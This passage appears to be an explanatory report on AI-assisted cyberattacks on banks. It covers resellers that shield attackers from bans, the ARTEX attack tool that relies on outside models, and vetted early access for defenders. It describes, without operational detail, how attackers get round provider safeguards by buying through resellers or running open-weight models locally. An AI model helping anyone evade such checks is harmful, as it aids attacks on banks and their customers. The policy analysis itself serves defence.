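Resellers can make it harder for AI companies to ban attackers. The attacker in South Korea probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so DeepSeek may have had no account to ban. A provider can require resellers by contract to check customers' identities and keep records, and cut off those that don't comply. These contract terms don't work for an open-weight model, because a reseller can run it on its own computers without a contract. Governments would have to regulate the reseller directly, which is difficult if it operates abroad.

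On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the bank attacks, the developer of ARTEX announced that the program would become closed-source because it had been misused. The developer said there would be no more public versions or support and denied responsibility for illegal use, The Straits Times reports. The program's page on the code-sharing site GitHub also disappeared.

By then, hundreds of servers were running ARTEX, and modified versions were still available elsewhere. The withdrawal may still have some effect over time, because new users have to find a copy they can trust, and old copies will become less useful as security companies learn to detect them, unless somebody else maintains the tool. The withdrawal also ends updates for people who use ARTEX for legitimate security testing.

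ARTEX also needs an outside model, which gives AI companies another chance to intervene. A provider that recognises requests from ARTEX can examine them more closely or refuse them, even if the user's copy is months old. A user who connects ARTEX to an open-weight model on their own machine avoids this check as well.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Critics of restrictions argue that honest users obey them while criminals look for alternatives. A bank will not buy access through an anonymous reseller or use somebody else's account. If it can't get the best model, its security team has to use a weaker one and may find a flaw later than an attacker does. South Korea's network rules put some banks in this position even when AI companies were willing to serve them.

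AI companies can give vetted defenders access to a model before everyone else, as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's scheme do. A maker of widely used software can then fix a flaw for millions of users before most attackers have a model that could find it. This approach suits large software companies and big banks, which have the staff to use the results.

The case for limiting access is less convincing for organisations outside Glasswing. Even after its June expansion, Glasswing had fewer members than South Korea alone has financial firms on its inspection list. Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced defensive tools may stay concentrated in a few countries and institutions. They also argue that authorities cannot rely on limiting access, because these abilities will spread anyway.

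A small firm also benefits when its software supplier has access and sends out a fix, so vetting does not have to reach every small firm directly. AI companies could give priority to suppliers whose programs many small firms use, including those in poorer countries. APRA has encouraged organisations with early access to share what they learn with others in their industry, which would spread the benefit further.

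Vetted access also depends on the government that controls it, as the June withdrawal showed. A bank that uses such a model for essential security work needs a second model ready, even a less capable one.
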